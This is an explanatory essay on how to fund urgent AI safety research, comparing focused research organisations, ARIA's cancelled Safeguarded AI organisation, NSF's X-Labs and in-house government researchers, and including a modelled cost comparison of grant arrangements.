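In FAS's interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone says an FRO is probably the wrong choice if an existing institution could do the work with more money, or if the goal is too broad. Much urgent AI safety work fails this test. For instance, testing each new model for dangerous behaviour is a continuing service with no final product. An FRO's staff don't have to keep applying for grants, but they aren't free to take up whatever question becomes urgent. An FRO would be better suited to building a tool that many safety researchers need and no company would give away, such as software for inspecting the internals of very large models.

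Convergent has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders, according to its *About us* page, and had launched ten FROs in the United States by the end of 2025. One of them, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, has increased nearly 30-fold the number of samples whose proteins scientists can analyse at once. Another supports Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which companies now use to build AI for mathematics. These are the founders' own examples, and Rodriques himself calls the model an early-stage experiment.

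The best public record of how long it takes to set up an FRO comes from Britain. By October 2024 Convergent Research had agreed to work with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and its *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA* promised an open call for spring 2025. Nearly 100 teams applied. Five of them spent six months developing their plans, and Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium* invited funders and others to hear their pitches in December. Convergent Research (2026) announced the launch of two organisations on 21 April 2026, about a year after the call and at least 18 months after the partnership began. Both organisations still had staff to recruit.

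Neither Echo Labs nor Meridial works on AI safety. According to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), Echo Labs has £7 million from ARIA and will model ecosystems. Meridial has £14 million and is building a microscope to track connections in living brains. One of the five teams had proposed hardware to help govern AI systems, but that team was not part of the April launch.

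No FRO devoted to AI safety seems to be operating yet. The nearest proposal, Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor*, calls for the US government to give an FRO $100 million to secure 100 million lines of widely used code before 2030. The FRO would use AI to rewrite the code in Rust, a programming language that prevents a common class of security flaws. The goal is specific enough for an FRO, but ordinary coding agents may be able to do the job cheaply before a new organisation has finished hiring.

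AI safety has some permanent non-profits with large budgets. FAR.AI, a research organisation, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Having several funders protects it if one closes a programme, though each may want its own reports.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

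ARIA gives its programme directors unusual freedom to change course. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple designed, aimed to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety for uses such as running a power grid. The programme had three parts, according to ARIA (2024), and its first funding call, published on 11 April 2024, offered £3.5 million for one of them, the mathematical tools. Another part, Technical Area 2, was to develop the machine learning that would use those tools.

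ARIA wanted to give a single £18 million grant for all of Technical Area 2 to one new British non-profit. It ruled out companies, and it ruled out universities as direct hosts, because it did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. In April 2025 ARIA invited teams to apply for the first phase, in which it paid a handful of them to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA's second call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), was open to everyone and gave these dates.

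| Step | Planned date | Days after first-phase call |
|---|---|---|
| First-phase call | 2 April 2025 | 0 |
| Second-phase call | 25 June 2025 | 84 |
| Deadline for full proposals | 1 October 2025 | 182 |
| Applicants hear the result | 17 November 2025 | 229 |
| Parties sign the grant | By 15 December 2025 | 257 |
| Funding ends | End of 2027 | 1,003 |

The 47 days from deadline to decision would have been quick for a grant of this size, although elsewhere in the same document ARIA said the final selection would be in December. Most of the time went into designing the organisation. Applicants could use up to 40 pages to explain its board, legal form, security and finances, and only 10 for the research. They also needed outside pledges of at least £3.6 million. ARIA encouraged them to submit letters from people who had agreed to join if the grant was awarded, which could have shortened the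 first round of hiring.

ARIA never created the organisation. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model in the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities that the new team was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. Near the deadline for proposals, Dalrymple told two colleagues that the panel would probably choose nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA's chief executive agreed on a call soon afterwards.

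That was much faster than founding the organisation and then closing it. But some applicants had spent months writing proposals and persuading donors to make pledges, and even Dalrymple had not realised that stopping so late was possible. ARIA had anticipated part of the problem, because it asked applicants to predict how general AI progress would affect their results. It could also have told them in advance what progress would make it cancel the call.

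Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of projects on physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity, while the teams building mathematical tools kept their contracts. It published a new plan in May 2026, with a call open until 1 July for teams to build or attack highly secure software. ARIA has since opened rolling applications for the building work, according to its *Funded projects*.

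The programme could adapt because ARIA had divided the money among many contracts and had not yet signed the largest, an £18 million grant. If ARIA had signed it a few months earlier, it would have had to renegotiate the new organisation's purpose with a board that it had insisted should be independent.

### NSF's Tech Labs

In December 2025, NSF announced Tech Labs, a plan to fund independent research teams with up to $1 billion. According to the American Institute of Physics, NSF expected to issue a call for proposals in spring 2026 and select teams by the end of June. In May, NSF renamed the initiative X-Labs and raised the sum to $1.5 billion over ten years. On 7 December 2026, five months later than planned, NSF announced that it intended to select seven teams, all working on scientific instruments. One of them, Theia Labs, comes from Convergent.

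These first awards, called Phase 0, pay only for planning. NSF allows up to $1.5 million for this phase and up to $50 million a year for a team that reaches Phase 1. Phase 0 was due to start in December and last nine months, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. If NSF keeps to that schedule, the seven teams can move on to the larger awards around September 2027, about 21 months after the first announcement.

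AI safety is not among the five topics that NSF has chosen so far. The closest is "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems", which might leave room for some safety work. In September 2026 NSF asked the public to suggest more topics, which gave researchers a chance to propose AI safety. An AI safety lab might still be a poor fit, because NSF wants technology that private investors will eventually pay to expand. A test that shows a product is dangerous may be valuable to the public but attract no investors.

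NSF pays X-Labs as they reach agreed milestones. This gives taxpayers some protection, but a team with fixed milestones is less free to switch to an urgent question. A similar program for AI safety could tie part of the budget to milestones and leave the rest for unforeseen questions.

### Researchers on the government's own staff

A government institute can also hire researchers and give them urgent work directly, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it built its hardest cyber test. Recruiting can take a government body months, but once staff arrive, they can answer several questions in a row. They can also help judge outside proposals, as they did for the Alignment Project.

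Keeping them may be harder. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group working on alignment theory, set up a non-profit called Sequent in June 2026. They believed that alignment research was not on track. The organisation, since renamed Resolution, has a large office in Berkeley, California, and remote staff in cities including London and Melbourne, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*.

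Their knowledge is still useful to the field, and founders who have worked together can probably start faster than strangers. But the British government can no longer assign these people to a problem. An institute that depends on in-house staff for urgent work needs enough of them to carry on when several leave at once.

### Does secure money make researchers slower?

A team with several years of guaranteed money may feel less pressure to finish. Myers and Tham tested this in their survey. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 US universities, and 3.3% completed the questionnaire. Each respondent imagined receiving an unexpected grant for any research they liked. The researchers randomly varied the grant's size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Respondents then chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make from five options: working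 faster, taking more risks, pursuing new directions, enlarging current projects and being more accurate.

Overall, 36% chose working faster. Longer and larger grants reduced that share:

change in share = −0.056 × ln(ratio of lengths) − 0.025 × ln(ratio of amounts)

Doubling a grant's length lowers the share by 3.9 percentage points, and extending it from two years to ten lowers the share by nine. Doubling the amount lowers it by 1.7 points. Myers and Tham call these effects small, because a more realistic change of 15–30% in a grant's design shifts the share by only one or two points. They think the result means that scientists often race one another for resources, so those who already have money feel less need to hurry.

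Larger grants also made respondents more likely to expand their current projects. They seemed to make respondents less likely to pursue new directions, but that result was no longer statistically significant once Myers and Tham allowed for the number of effects they had tested. If real, the effect would be worrying for a team meant to switch to new questions. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure, so a short-term employee of a new organisation may stay cautious however long the grant lasts.

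This was a thought experiment, and nobody measured how fast the respondents worked. They had to pick two changes, so someone who left out speed may have cared more about two others. Professors choosing their own subjects also differ from a team with a manager and a list of urgent questions. The results are a reason to set deadlines for a block-funded team, but they don't show that the team would lose as much time as it saves by not writing applications.

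The professors did not value long grants very highly either. In a second experiment, they were willing to give up only about $57,000, or 7% of an average grant, for each extra year. A funder that offers more years by cutting the annual budget may struggle to attract good people.

### Four urgent questions in two years

Suppose four urgent questions arise, at months 0, 6, 12 and 18. One team can answer each in four months, at a cost of £100,000 a month. Each answer is worth one point if work starts at once, and loses half its value for every 12 months of delay.

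With separate grants, a team needs five months to write an application, get a decision and sign the agreement. If staff find other jobs between grants, the team needs another four months to hire replacements. With block funding, an existing team needs half a month to agree on the question and plan the work. A new organisation needs a year to set up, as the British FROs did, and then works through the questions in order.

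| Arrangement (invented example) | Months from question to start | Answers within two years | Points, out of 4 | Cost | Points per £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate grants, staff stay | 5 | 3 | 3.0 | £1.6 million | 1.9 |
| Separate grants, staff leave | 9 | 2 | 2.4 | £1.6 million | 1.5 |
| Block funding, existing team | 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | £2.4 million | 1.6 |
| Block funding, new organisation | 12, 10, 8 and 6 | 3 | 2.4 | £1.6 million plus set-up | Below 1.5 |

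The block-funded existing team is by far the fastest, but the funder pays it for all 24 months, including eight in which it has no urgent question. Separate grants are better value if someone else, such as a university, might pay the staff while they wait. Block funding is better value if a team on separate grants has to rehire each time. It is also better value if the answers lose half their value in six months instead of 12, when it yields 1.6 points per £1 million, against 1.4 for separate grants with staff who stay. Block funding becomes better value still if the existing team can do other useful research in its eight spare months.

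Even if secure funding led the existing team to spend six months on each question instead of four, the team would still keep up with new questions. Each answer would arrive six and a half months after the question arose, compared with nine months under separate grants.

The new organisation does badly because the first two questions arrive before it opens. If questions kept coming every six months, it would not clear its backlog until month 36. Founding a new organisation makes sense if the funder expects urgent questions for many years or no existing team can do the work. A funder that needs answers sooner could pay an existing team to start while the founder recruits.

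The example leaves out rejections. With separate grants, a funder that approves three applications in five would pay for 2.4 of the four questions on average. It might reject the least important ones, and block funding removes that check.

### Goals, oversight and the end of the money

ARIA's cancelled organisation shows how quickly AI progress can make a goal obsolete. Convergent had a milder version of this problem with its FROs. It first gave them fixed technical milestones, like those in military research contracts, but found that nobody could predict the right ones years ahead. Its FROs now keep one clear long-term aim, revise their near-term goals several times a year, and set points at which they may abandon the project. A funder of AI safety could review a team's near-term goals, and whether the project should continue, every six months and after any model release that makes the team's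 main task much easier.

A team with more freedom is harder to hold to account. Researchers may choose interesting questions over urgent ones, and if they don't have to reapply, no outsider regularly compares their plans with the alternatives. Convergent sits on the boards of its FROs and helps to replace leaders when necessary. It also advises founders to hire a coach, since few scientists have learned to manage a large team.

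The funder should not require approval for every project, because that would bring back the delay this funding is meant to avoid. It could let the team start any project of up to four months without permission, provided the work passes a check for misuse. Every quarter, the team would report which projects it started, finished and turned down. Once a year, people who use the research could judge whether it answered the right questions in time to be useful.

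Block funding also ends, and good staff may leave before it does. Suppose staff want to know six months ahead whether they will keep their jobs, and the funder takes seven and a half months to decide and issue a grant, which is roughly how long NSF takes. The team then has to apply 13 and a half months before its money runs out. A team with a five-year grant can work for almost four years before applying, while one with a two-year grant has to apply after ten and a half months, probably before it has much to show.

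Marblestone and Gamick find it especially hard to raise money mid-project, so they try to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start. They also ask each FRO to plan early for what will happen to its tools, which might go to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company. A few FROs have become new non-profits. Rodriques advises founders with long-term funding to publish early and keep talking to funders even when they don't need money.

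A team that expects to be needed for longer could ask for rolling renewal. The funder would start by committing three years of funding, then decide each year whether to add another year. If it declined, the team would still have two years to finish its work, and its staff would have time to find other jobs.
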